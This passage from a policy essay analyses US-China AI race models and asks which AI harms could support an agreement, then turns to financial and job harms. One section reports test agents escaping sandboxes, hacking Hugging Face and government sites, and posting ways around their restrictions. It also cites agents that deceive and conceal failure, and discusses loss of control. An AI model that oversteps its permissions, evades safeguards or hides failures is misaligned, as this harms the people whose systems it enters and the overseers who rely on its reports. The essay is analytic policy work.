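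The model also makes agreement look too easy for ordinary harms. Each formula ends in −1 because a catastrophe in the model destroys the prize as well as doing damage C. That is reasonable for human extinction, but if criminals used a stolen AI model to shut down hospitals, the winner would still have its lead in AI. Without the −1, the thresholds for a mutual pause at W = 0.2 are 0.28 for the leading state and 0.76 for the lagging state. The lagging state would therefore prefer to pause only if the damage exceeded about three quarters of the prize's value.

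Few shared harms short of a catastrophe come near that level. But if the precaution also reduces speed by only a fifth, the lagging state's threshold falls to 0.25. So an agreement on smaller harms is possible in this model, as long as it requires only precautions that slow the states slightly and the states don't see the race as winner-takes-all.

### When one careless state is enough

Only the winner's precautions matter in the moratorium model. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume instead that both countries suffer the full harm if either accelerates at the expense of safety, whichever finishes first.

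Let the first country to reach artificial general intelligence gain *A* and the second *B*. If one country accelerates and the other doesn't, the careful one comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Accelerating costs each country *c*. A country therefore gains by accelerating against a careful rival if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

With the invented values *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.3, the left side is 1.2. If the shared cost is below 1.2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate, but above 1.2, mutual care is stable.

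Mutual acceleration also remains stable, no matter how large *c* becomes. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will suffer the shared harm anyway, so it may as well try to come first. Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, find that a state will pause alone if the catastrophe is bad enough.

The better assumption depends on the harm. If only the most advanced system in the world could escape human control, the leading state's caution would remove most of the danger. But if the harm comes from a downloadable model that helps amateurs make a pathogen, one careless developer is enough to cause it. The leading state's caution then just delays the harm until another state's developers catch up, which may take only months. An agreement on this second kind of harm has to include every state that could build such a model.

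Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds. In each round there is some chance that nobody reaches artificial general intelligence, and both countries then get whatever benefits ordinary AI has brought them in the meantime. Cooperation is easier to sustain if the decisive breakthrough seems far off and careful development brings large benefits before then. A government convinced that the breakthrough will come next year has little reason to care about those benefits.

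RAND's later work is more pessimistic. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but that each does better by sabotaging the other. In his model, repeated play, new "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike all make the competition worse. He finds an opening for cooperation only when he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous systems and AI that pursues the wrong goals. Even then, the cooperation is against proliferation, a narrower aim than ending the race.

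### What happens when rivals can respond

The states in the moratorium model choose once, but a real government can slow down, watch what its rival does and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this kind of competition in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. The players in their model are profit-maximising companies, but they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

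Two companies choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, less than 1. There is no risk as long as the more capable company's technology stays within what safety research can handle. Once the technology goes further, a disaster can strike at any time and end both companies' profits for good. The risk stays the same or rises as the technology moves further ahead of safety research, and it persists during a pause until that research catches up.

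Each company's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both companies always advance at full speed, with pacing, in which equally capable companies advance at the same pace as safety research.

The result depends on how dangerous racing is. They summarise the danger in one number, the effective hazard, and find two cutoffs. The lower one is (1 − *g*)(α − β), the extra growth in profit when both companies race instead of pacing. The upper one is (1 − *g*)α, the extra growth a company gets from its own racing when it takes the rival's speed as given. In their numerical example α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1:

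- If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and no equilibrium of the basic model keeps the companies pacing forever. The danger is too small to justify the lost growth.
- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Both companies prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about simply by slowing down.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will.

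An agreement matters most when the danger is in the middle range. When the danger is small, an agreement would require the parties to act against their interests, and when it is very large, they have reason to slow down without one. In the middle, an agreement could give each side reason to expect the other to hold back. It could also be self-enforcing, with each side pacing as long as the other does and both racing from then on if either breaks away. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat to race is credible over the range where pacing and racing are both equilibria, provided that the risk never exceeds the upper cutoff.

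### The leader gives up its lead

The companies rarely start equally advanced, and in the pacing equilibrium the leader shows most of the restraint. If it is ahead of safety research, it pauses, sometimes after racing a little further. If it is exactly in step with safety research, it slows to the speed of that research. The follower races until it catches up, and then they slow down together.

In the numerical example, whether the leader slows down depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. The effective hazard is 0.9, and the leader has a capability of 0.20 and the follower 0.10. If the leader expects the follower to pace after catching up, it slows down. If it expects the follower to keep racing, it races at once, because racing is worth 0.3448 to it and slowing down is worth 0.3396, a difference of about 1.5%.

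The comparison with states is hardest to accept here. A company in the model loses some profit when its rival advances, but it doesn't care about being first for its own sake. An American government would be giving up a lead of six to eight months, and the previous section's example of relative gains shows why it might refuse even if a deal would be more profitable for its companies. The leader in the model also refuses if it starts too far ahead of safety research, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

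In other respects, states may find restraint easier than companies do. The companies in the model count only their own lost profits, while a government would also care about its citizens' losses. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the players counted any of these wider losses.

Stronger rivalry can also make pacing easier. The lower cutoff falls as β rises, so if the risk beyond the safety threshold is constant, pacing becomes possible at lower levels of danger when each company's progress hurts the other more. In a race that neither can win outright, strong rivals cancel out much of each other's gains, so they have less to lose by slowing down. In the moratorium model, by contrast, a larger winner's advantage always makes a pause harder, because a state can break the pause without any response from its rival.

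Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety research favours pacing. Intuitively, a company that keeps pace with safety research gives up less growth when that research moves quickly. But even very fast safety research does not rule out the racing equilibrium. In the model from their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a company that stops can never start again. A treaty with regular reviews would be closer to the newer model, since a state could resume development if its rival broke the rules.

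### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that each company sees the other's progress immediately. They suppose instead that a new model becomes visible only when the company deploys it, after a fixed lag *L*. A company that breaks an agreement can race for that long before its rival notices, building a lead of *L* × (1 − *g*). The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap.

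In the middle range of danger, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the longest lag at which pacing holds is 0.61 units of time, where one unit is the time a company needs, at full speed, to multiply its own profit by about seven. At a hazard of 0.7, the longest lag is only 0.20 units. An agreement can therefore tolerate less secrecy when the technology is less dangerous. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because the companies would hold back out of fear for themselves.

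In this model, the delay before American companies release their best AI systems also leaves time to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten it.

Knowing more about a rival does not always make a race safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. Each starts with some capability and decides how much speed to give up for safety. A disaster hurts both equally. The model compares what happens when states know neither state's capability, only their own, or both.

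When both states' capability levels are public, the states compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to get ahead if they learn they are close. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. In one worked example, public information lowers the risk of disaster until decisiveness reaches about 6, and raises it in more decisive races. At a decisiveness of 6, a state with a performance lead of 0.5 wins 95% of the time, on a scale where capability runs from 0 to 1.44. States that know neither side's capability are never more dangerous than states that know only their own.

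This model probably overstates how reckless states would be, because it gives a disaster a payoff of zero, which is no worse than losing to a complete enemy. This corresponds to C = 0 in the moratorium model. A government that regarded a disaster as worse than defeat would be more careful.

Two Cold War examples illustrate the effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed, without proving it, that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States responded by building missiles quickly. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles, while it had 40 itself. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that a public demonstration of a real Soviet lead might have discouraged the Americans. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 publicly showed that the two states were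 close, and the United States sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. These cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager chose them to illustrate it, and there are other explanations for both races.

The two papers on secrecy seem to conflict because they deal with different kinds of information. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager consider learning who is ahead before states make a single choice, while Fudenberg and Koh consider learning what a rival is doing while there is still time to respond. An agreement mainly needs information about what a rival is doing. Two states could report skipped required tests to each other without publishing a ranking of their best models, although any close inspection would probably also reveal something about who is ahead.

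In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's model, the race becomes more dangerous when the losing state's precautions also affect the outcome, because each state then bears only part of the responsibility for safety and leaves more of it to the other. That assumption fits many of the harms discussed here, because both American and Chinese companies release powerful AI models, and a state that comes second keeps building them.

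### What the models leave out

In all these models, both sides have the same view of how harmful a disaster would be, but real governments act on their own beliefs. The thresholds for W = 1 suggest that a pause can depend on which side is more worried. Suppose the leading state believes C is 3 and the lagging state believes it is 1. The lagging state would break a mutual pause, so both race. If the beliefs are swapped, both states are above their thresholds and a mutual pause is stable. A leader that wants a pause may therefore gain more by convincing its rival of the danger than by becoming more worried itself.

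Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising. They cite open letters from researchers, a poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and several governments' AI safety institutes. Much of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, so it reveals little about what the lagging state, whose threshold is higher, believes. They also note that shortly after the 2025 statement against superintelligence, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion of investment. A government can also found a safety institute without believing that a catastrophe would outweigh the benefits of winning.

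The models also include only two players, and they leave out states with no frontier developer. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states would leave less room for a moratorium, as earlier work on AI races found. A pause by the two leaders also gives the states behind them time to catch up, so a longer pause has to include more states. This is less of a problem for precautions that barely slow development.

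Finally, a state is made up of people whose aims can differ and change. Roussel and colleagues give the example of the United States, where the party in power competes for the presidency every four years and may put short-term results first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when the players care less about the future, because the benefits of racing come early and the danger builds up later. A president who expects to leave office before the worst risks arrive could therefore reasonably choose to race, even if the country as a whole would do better to slow down.

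## Which safety harms do leading and lagging states share?

The models of AI races assume that a disaster hurts both states. But real accidents may stay inside one country, or damage one state while its rival benefits. A government that doesn't expect a harm will not give anything up to prevent it.

### Four tests

Leaving aside damage to markets and jobs, an AI harm can support an agreement if it passes four tests:

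- It crosses borders. Otherwise each government can deal with it through its own laws.
- It hits both the leading and the lagging state. A leak of American technology that helps China is not a shared harm, however much it angers Washington.
- Restraint by both states reduces it. They gain little by holding back if a developer in a third country can soon cause the same damage.
- Both governments believe in it. In the moratorium model, one doubting state can be enough to break a mutual pause.

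Few harms clearly pass or fail, so most results are matters of degree. The first three tests are about the harms themselves. The fourth is easier to apply to all the harms together, because it is about governments and much of the evidence for it comes from the same few documents.

### AI agents that exceed their instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its new models could hack, with their normal safety restrictions switched off. *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026) describes how the models left the sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts thousands of AI models and datasets. OpenAI at first said the models were looking for the answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, found that about 700 of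 some 1,200 agents took part.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this the most severe event the company had seen. But the event is poor evidence for the first test, because Hugging Face is also an American company. The problem is not limited to OpenAI. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

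Two other incidents clearly crossed borders. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* reports that OpenAI agents took over a wiki for German programmers in May and June and posted more than 10,000 messages there, including test answers and ways around their restrictions. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that OpenAI agents had opened non-public files on the portal of Medicare, part of his government's healthcare system. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* describes this as the first known case of AI hacking a government network. OpenAI told CNN that the Australian incident happened in June but that the company learned of it only in August.

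In the US, the same company's agents also used login credentials they had found online to get public data from the Census Bureau. The research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried a rudimentary hack on a Department of Education website and failed, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*.

So this harm has already affected the leading state and at least two lagging states. There is less evidence for China. None of these reports identifies an American agent that entered a Chinese system, or a Chinese agent that entered an American one, but such a case could easily have gone unnoticed or unreported. Daily Pakistan's *US Govt Websites targeted by OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents* reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations around the world that its agents may have misbehaved on their websites. Transluce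 found further activity that it could not clearly trace to OpenAI.

The best-documented Chinese case stayed inside China. The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* reports that agents on infrastructure linked to Tencent's cloud service repeatedly tried to get information, such as the usual entrances to parks and zoos, from Amap, Alibaba's map service. The research group Swarmchasers recorded 2,818 attempts between 28 September and 8 October, most of which failed. Tencent acknowledged the behaviour, said it did not come from its Hunyuan models, and found no sign of deliberate targeting.

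This was much milder than the American incidents. But *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (The Star, 2026) reports that Chinese agents have also learned to deceive, get around restrictions and conceal failure. As they become more capable, they could presumably cause incidents abroad, as American agents already have.

Restraint works well against this harm. If American companies contain their tests better, fewer American agents will end up on German and Australian websites, whatever Chinese companies do. The precautions also require fairly little sacrifice. Tencent responded by strengthening its network controls and its monitoring of agents, and a company can do both while still building better models.

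The precautions may be so cheap that companies take them without a treaty, especially when their own country's agencies are among the victims. But a company has less reason to look for damage abroad or to report it quickly. An agreement could help most by shortening delays like the one between June and August in the Australian case.

### Loss of control

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, described the probes of US government websites as "another example of a loss of human control". The 2026 incidents were at most warnings of loss of control in the stricter sense, since OpenAI could still shut down its agents once it found them.

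In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) separate the danger of losing control of a superintelligence from two older dangers present in any arms race, falling behind a rival and ending up in a war. A state might win the race and then find that it cannot control what it has built. The system would then hold the power that each state had hoped to win, and citizens of the winning state would be no safer than anyone else.

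On this argument, loss of control passes the first two tests better than any other harm. But no incident has demonstrated it, so the result depends on whether a system that escapes human control is possible and how soon it might appear. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They also acknowledge doubts that this would transform the world quickly, because even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

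American caution alone would help only until Chinese developers caught up, so reducing this harm requires restraint from both countries. That restraint is a large sacrifice, because it may mean delaying the most capable models rather than securing them better.

The two states might also disagree about who is giving something up. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Scott Kennedy, an adviser at an American think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that China is more focused on using AI in manufacturing, robotics and other industries. If he is right, China would give up little by promising restraint, and American developers would have to hold back more.

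Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, doubts that China has chosen to lag. He told the newspaper that leaders of top Chinese laboratories complain openly about a shortage of computing power. If he is right, a promise of restraint would be a bigger sacrifice for China than it appears, and Beijing might abandon it once it had enough chips.

### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

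Cyberattacks and pathogens plainly cross borders and can hit both states.

The evidence is better for cyberattacks. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that banks and other companies made urgent repairs and the US Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to fix the flaws. Officials worried that criminals or terrorists could use the model to disrupt the global financial system, which would hurt China too.

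None of the 2026 incidents involved a biological weapon, so that danger is more speculative. But in one respect it is a better subject for agreement than hacking, because both governments would like powerful hacking tools for themselves, while neither has an obvious use for a commercial model that helps an amateur start an epidemic.

The third test is harder, because one careless developer may be enough. Suppose developers in three states could each build a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen, and each has a 20% chance of letting it out in a given year. (These numbers are invented.) The chance that at least one gets out is

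1 − 0.8³ = 49%

If one state stops its developer completely, the chance falls by 13 percentage points to 36%. If a second does so, it falls by another 16 points to 20%, and if the third joins, it falls by the remaining 20 points to zero. Each state therefore reduces the risk more by stopping its developer when the others do too, which is a good reason to negotiate. An agreement between two states still leaves a substantial risk if a third can build the same model.

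This is less of a problem now than it may become, because few states have a developer near the frontier. For a while, the United States and China could remove most of the danger posed by the newest models. Later they would need other states to join, or better defences against the models those states' developers release.

### Stolen and openly released models

Criminals who want a model without its safeguards can steal its weights, or download them if the developer has released them. The damage may look the same either way, but governments' reasons for preventing theft are quite different from their reasons for preventing open release.

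Theft of model weights by a criminal group threatens both states, but theft by a rival government is not a shared harm because the thief gains much of what the victim loses. Even copying that falls short of stealing weights causes bitter disputes. Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of data that models process) from American models. The agencies thought the Chinese government might have known about the extraction.

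The two states could still agree to guard their own model weights against criminals. Each would be safer if the other did so, and neither would slow down much. But a promise not to steal each other's weights would be much like a promise not to spy. China would also give up more, because it has more to gain from copying.

Open release is different because it has benefits that governments may not want to lose. After a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems in July, the American company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyse data from the attack. American models had refused to help because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026).

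Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. His company earns its money from open models, so he is not neutral. Still, the case makes it hard to treat every open release as a harm. Attackers and defenders can use the same open model, and the balance probably changes as models improve.

The third test is also hard to pass here. Once people have copied a released model, the developer can't recall it. If the United States and China showed restraint, they would delay the spread of a dangerous ability only until somebody else released a model that had it.

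### What do the two governments say they fear?

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American government and company documents in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025). They collected 430 quotations, sorted them by topic, and judged whether the two countries' views of each risk overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly.

They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy. The two risks with strong overlap were unreliable systems and systems that give users too little information about how they work. These are among the less useful topics for a treaty because they mainly affect a product's own users and each government can regulate them at home.

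Most of the harms that cross borders fell under dangerous capabilities or weak cybersecurity, where the overlap was moderate:

- **Biological and chemical weapons.** The documents agreed quite closely about the danger of misuse. But a Chinese standards committee mentioned such weapons in one draft of a safety standard and removed them from a later one. A state-linked Chinese institute tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", along with gambling and pornography. The American documents asked how much AI would add to what a weapon-maker could already find on the internet.
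- **Cyberattacks.** Both sides mentioned the danger, and a Chinese standard noted that AI could write malware. The American documents also worried about improving the cyber abilities of rival states.
- **Theft of weights.** Both sides wanted developers to protect their models. This agreement covers only each country's own models.
- **Loss of control.** Siddiqui and colleagues found some Chinese concern about systems that copy themselves or evade oversight, but much more discussion in the United States.

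The study is already dated because its researchers collected the documents in April 2024, before the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from that order. The researchers acknowledge the change, but the American government may no longer hold the positions that overlapped in the study.

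Chinese views have also changed. In September 2025, two bodies under the country's internet regulator released version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies three relevant changes. The new version warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes removing sensitive material about these weapons from training data. It puts human control first in a new list of principles and proposes circuit breakers for extreme situations. It also contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open-weight models, such as criminals using them to train malicious models.

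China Daily reported that a commentary on the regulator's website went further, listing the long-term survival of humanity among the things the framework protects. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, by contrast, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to four people who attended.

The framework is not binding, and Sheehan and Singer say it doesn't lay the groundwork for any particular international agreement. They think Beijing still gives development more weight than risk. But they also conclude that the framework's main audience is domestic, which makes it better evidence of what Chinese officials believe than a speech to foreigners would be. Its weakest passage is on open models, where the only remedy is a vague call for better assessment of how their flaws spread.

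In a September 2026 article on the German wiki, China's Ministry of State Security warned that agents could teach one another to evade safeguards, and complained that the companies involved had not disclosed the activity promptly. The ministry has an obvious interest in embarrassing an American company, but it still told its own public that such agents are dangerous. ByteDance soon announced a unit for the safety of models and agents. Both governments seem to take the risk seriously, since they announced a channel for AI incidents that month.

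American officials now talk much less about losing control of AI than about losing the race. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who says he manages the relationship with China on AI, ruled out a pause because China would not pause. He also favours more open models, and told a House committee that they would stop large laboratories from capturing the regulators, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. So neither government currently believes in the harm from open release strongly enough to restrict it.

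The United States and China agree more on misuse. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, they discussed how to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Both had also signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which lists intentional misuse and problems of control as substantial risks, according to an excerpt in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). Signing a declaration requires little of a government, but the two returned to misuse three years later, after Mythos had given them a concrete reason for concern.

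### When a shared harm looks like an attack

Even if both governments fear the same event, they may disagree about who is responsible for it. A criminal in a third country might download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American bank. Beijing could call this a crime it had nothing to do with. Washington could blame China for releasing the model, or suspect that the criminal worked for Chinese intelligence.

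Bessent has come close to the second view. In an interview on 20 November 2026, he said that any AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models, which he called "dangerous" (Folha de Pernambuco, *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*). He thought America's best defence was to keep its laboratories in the lead (also reported in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

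His claim is too broad, because OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. He may be right that criminals prefer open models, since nobody can cut off a user who has downloaded one. But a lead protects the United States only if American defenders can use it to fix weaknesses before attackers find them, and it does not stop a Chinese company from releasing the next model.

More importantly for a treaty, his view changes the remedy. If misuse of Chinese models is a shared harm, Washington should ask Beijing for safeguards and offer some in return, but if it is a form of attack, Washington should try to stay ahead and limit China's access to chips. That approach gives China more reason to see a proposal for safeguards as another restriction. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally view American proposals to limit a capability as a trap.

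Some Chinese commentators make the same accusation against the United States. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, accused it of pursuing "AI for evil" and defended China's open models as a way to resist American dominance. People who hold this view see a limit on open release as an attempt by the United States to protect its monopoly.

Accidents involving agents can be just as ambiguous. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion before it knew that OpenAI was responsible, and reported it to the police as it would any other break-in. If the same agents had entered a Chinese ministry's network, investigators would have found an unexplained intrusion by an American system. They would have had good reason to suspect the American government, and an explanation from OpenAI a week later might not have convinced them.

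Bessent does not think rivalry rules out every agreement. In the same interview he said he wanted to reduce risks without breaking ties with China. But an agreement on cyber misuse would need a way to distinguish crimes and accidents from state attacks. Biological misuse is easier in this respect, since a government planning an attack would have to fear the disease spreading back to its own people.

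### Which harms pass best?

The harms below are ranked by how well they pass the tests, best first, not by how much damage each could do. Loss of control would probably come first in a ranking by damage.

| Harm | Crosses borders | Hits both states | Joint restraint reduces it | Both governments believe in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents that exceed their instructions | Yes, in several known cases | Yes, though no US-China case is documented here | Yes, at low cost | Mostly |
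| 2. Biological misuse | Very likely | Very likely | Yes, if every capable state joins | Mostly |
| 3. Cyber misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes, if every capable state joins | Yes, but each may see an attack |
| 4. Loss of control | Yes, if it happens | Yes, if it happens | Yes, at high cost | Partly |
| 5. Stolen weights | Yes | Only if the thief is not the rival | Yes, against criminals | Yes, for their own models |
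| 6. Openly released weights | Yes | Yes, but both also benefit | Only if nearly every developer joins | Barely |

AI agents rank narrowly ahead of biological misuse because they have already caused harm in several countries and the precautions are cheap. Biological misuse could do far more damage, and the US and Chinese governments both named it in official documents before the agent incidents happened. A confirmed agent incident between the two countries would strengthen the case for ranking agents first, unless one government interpreted it as an attack.

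There is more evidence of cyber misuse than of biological misuse, but it ranks lower as a shared harm because governments also hack each other. Loss of control could move up in the ranking if Washington came to fear it to the degree that the newer Chinese documents seem to express, or down if those documents turned out to have little influence on policy.

Stolen weights rank above openly released ones because each government already wants to protect its own models. Open release ranks last because both governments still see advantages in it. That could change if criminals used an open model to cause serious damage in both countries, but by then it would be too late to recall the model.

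## Could states agree on AI's economic harms?

The safety harms in the previous section benefit almost nobody. Economic harms are often different, because one country may gain what another loses. If a Chinese company sells a cheaper AI model and takes customers from an American one, the American company loses sales, but the Chinese company gains them and the customers save money. A treaty to prevent this would protect the American company at the expense of the Chinese company and the customers.

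### Real externalities and transfers

Economists call the American company's loss a pecuniary externality, a side effect that reaches people only through prices. A simpler word is "transfer", since one party's loss is another's gain. A real externality, such as the river pollution described earlier, destroys something of value without anyone else getting it, so only real externalities are plainly shared harms.

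Many economic losses are partly transfers and partly real damage. When share prices crash, the people who sold the day before have gained roughly what the buyers lost. The real damage comes later, if banks run short of money and stop lending to sound businesses, which then close. When a worker loses her job to a machine and soon finds another at lower pay, most of what she loses goes to her former employer and its customers. If she stays out of work for years, the country also loses what she would have produced.

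States can still make deals about transfers, as they do when they bargain over tariffs. But the side that loses has to get something else in return, so a common interest in avoiding damage is not enough.

### Financial instability

Suppose 20 investment funds own the same bonds, and each uses an AI model with a 5% chance of misreading a piece of bad news and selling everything. If the models make their mistakes independently, the chance that ten or more funds sell at once is about one in 90 million. If all 20 use the same model, it is one in 20. Real funds fall somewhere in between because they give their models different data and instructions. But the more alike the models are, the more likely the funds are to sell together, and the fall in prices can force others to sell too.

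The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies, identified this danger in 2024. The FSB calls it "market correlations" and lists it with cyber risks, weak oversight of models and dependence on outside suppliers. This dependence makes correlation more likely. PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI* reports that only a few companies supply the specialised hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models that banks use.

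Nobody knows how large the danger is. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) reports that the Financial Stability Board considers regulators' monitoring to be at an "early stage" and correlations particularly hard to track, partly because data are scarce. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund advised governments to address the greater speed and volatility that AI could bring to markets.

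In May 2026 the IMF warned about AI-powered cyberattacks, saying that losses from an extreme attack could leave banks short of funding, raise doubts about their solvency and disrupt wider markets, according to The Star's *IMF warns of 'inevitable' AI-powered threats to global financial system* (2026). It called for more international cooperation. The cause differs from that of models that trade alike, but the damage would spread similarly because banks share software, cloud platforms and payment systems, as Crowdfund Insider's *AI enabled Cyberattacks are Increasing Financial Stability Risks* explains.

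No state can count on gaining from a financial crash, although a few traders profit from any crash and a bank gains by using the best model available, even if all its rivals use it too. The United States would be hit first if the crash began in its markets. American allies would be hit soon after, since their banks often buy the same services. China is somewhat better protected, because it controls flows of capital and the leading American developers don't offer their models there, but its exporters would still lose customers. After the 2008 financial crisis, which began with American mortgages, China's exports fell by about 16% in a year.

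One state's rules would do some good even if other states didn't adopt them. A state could require its banks to test how their models react to the same shock, or to hold more capital against losses. But foreign funds that trade the same bonds under looser rules could still set off the crash. This externality makes the case for a joint rule fairly strong in principle, though regulators need better data before they can say what the rule should require.

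### Job losses

The evidence on jobs is better but disputed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and found no sign of widespread job losses. But between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was thus 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The gap among young workers arose mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more.

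Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked instead at recent graduates' unemployment in a monthly government survey of households. They found no spike in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who say they want a job but aren't officially unemployed adds nearly two percentage points to the rate but doesn't change the result. The Greek news site reporter.gr, in *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων;*, put the rate at 7.3%, higher than a year before but within the normal range.

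The two findings can both be true. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a café is missing from the exposed occupations, but she isn't unemployed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York figure that 42% of recent graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026. Such cases are therefore common, but the figure alone doesn't show that AI has made them more common.

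Researchers disagree more sharply about the cause. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between graduate unemployment and occupations that people can do remotely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap when they control for remote work, and it has kept widening. But they acknowledge that it shrinks when they control for education and is smaller in national surveys, and they do not claim that AI caused it. Young Americans seem to be finding it harder to enter some exposed occupations, and AI is one plausible reason.

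There is less evidence from other countries. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in Britain. In the euro area, youth unemployment was 15.1% in early 2026, 0.6 percentage points above its 2023 average. The European Central Bank notes that the evidence does not yet show that AI caused the pattern.

Even if AI is the cause, the loss is largely a transfer to other people. Employers save on wages, customers may pay less and some experienced workers do better. Some of these gains can also go abroad. If an American AI service replaces call-centre staff in the Philippines, the lagging state loses wages while the leading state gains profits. The Philippines might want a treaty on this, but the United States would have little reason to sign one.

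A government also doesn't need a treaty to protect workers. It can pay unemployment benefit and train people for other jobs whatever its rivals do. A ban on automation is harder to maintain alone, at least in industries that compete with imports. Public opinion differs too. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries cited in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), 69% of Chinese respondents but only 35% of Americans thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. The question was about AI in general, but the answers suggest that Beijing is under less public pressure than Washington to slow automation.

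### A tax on automation

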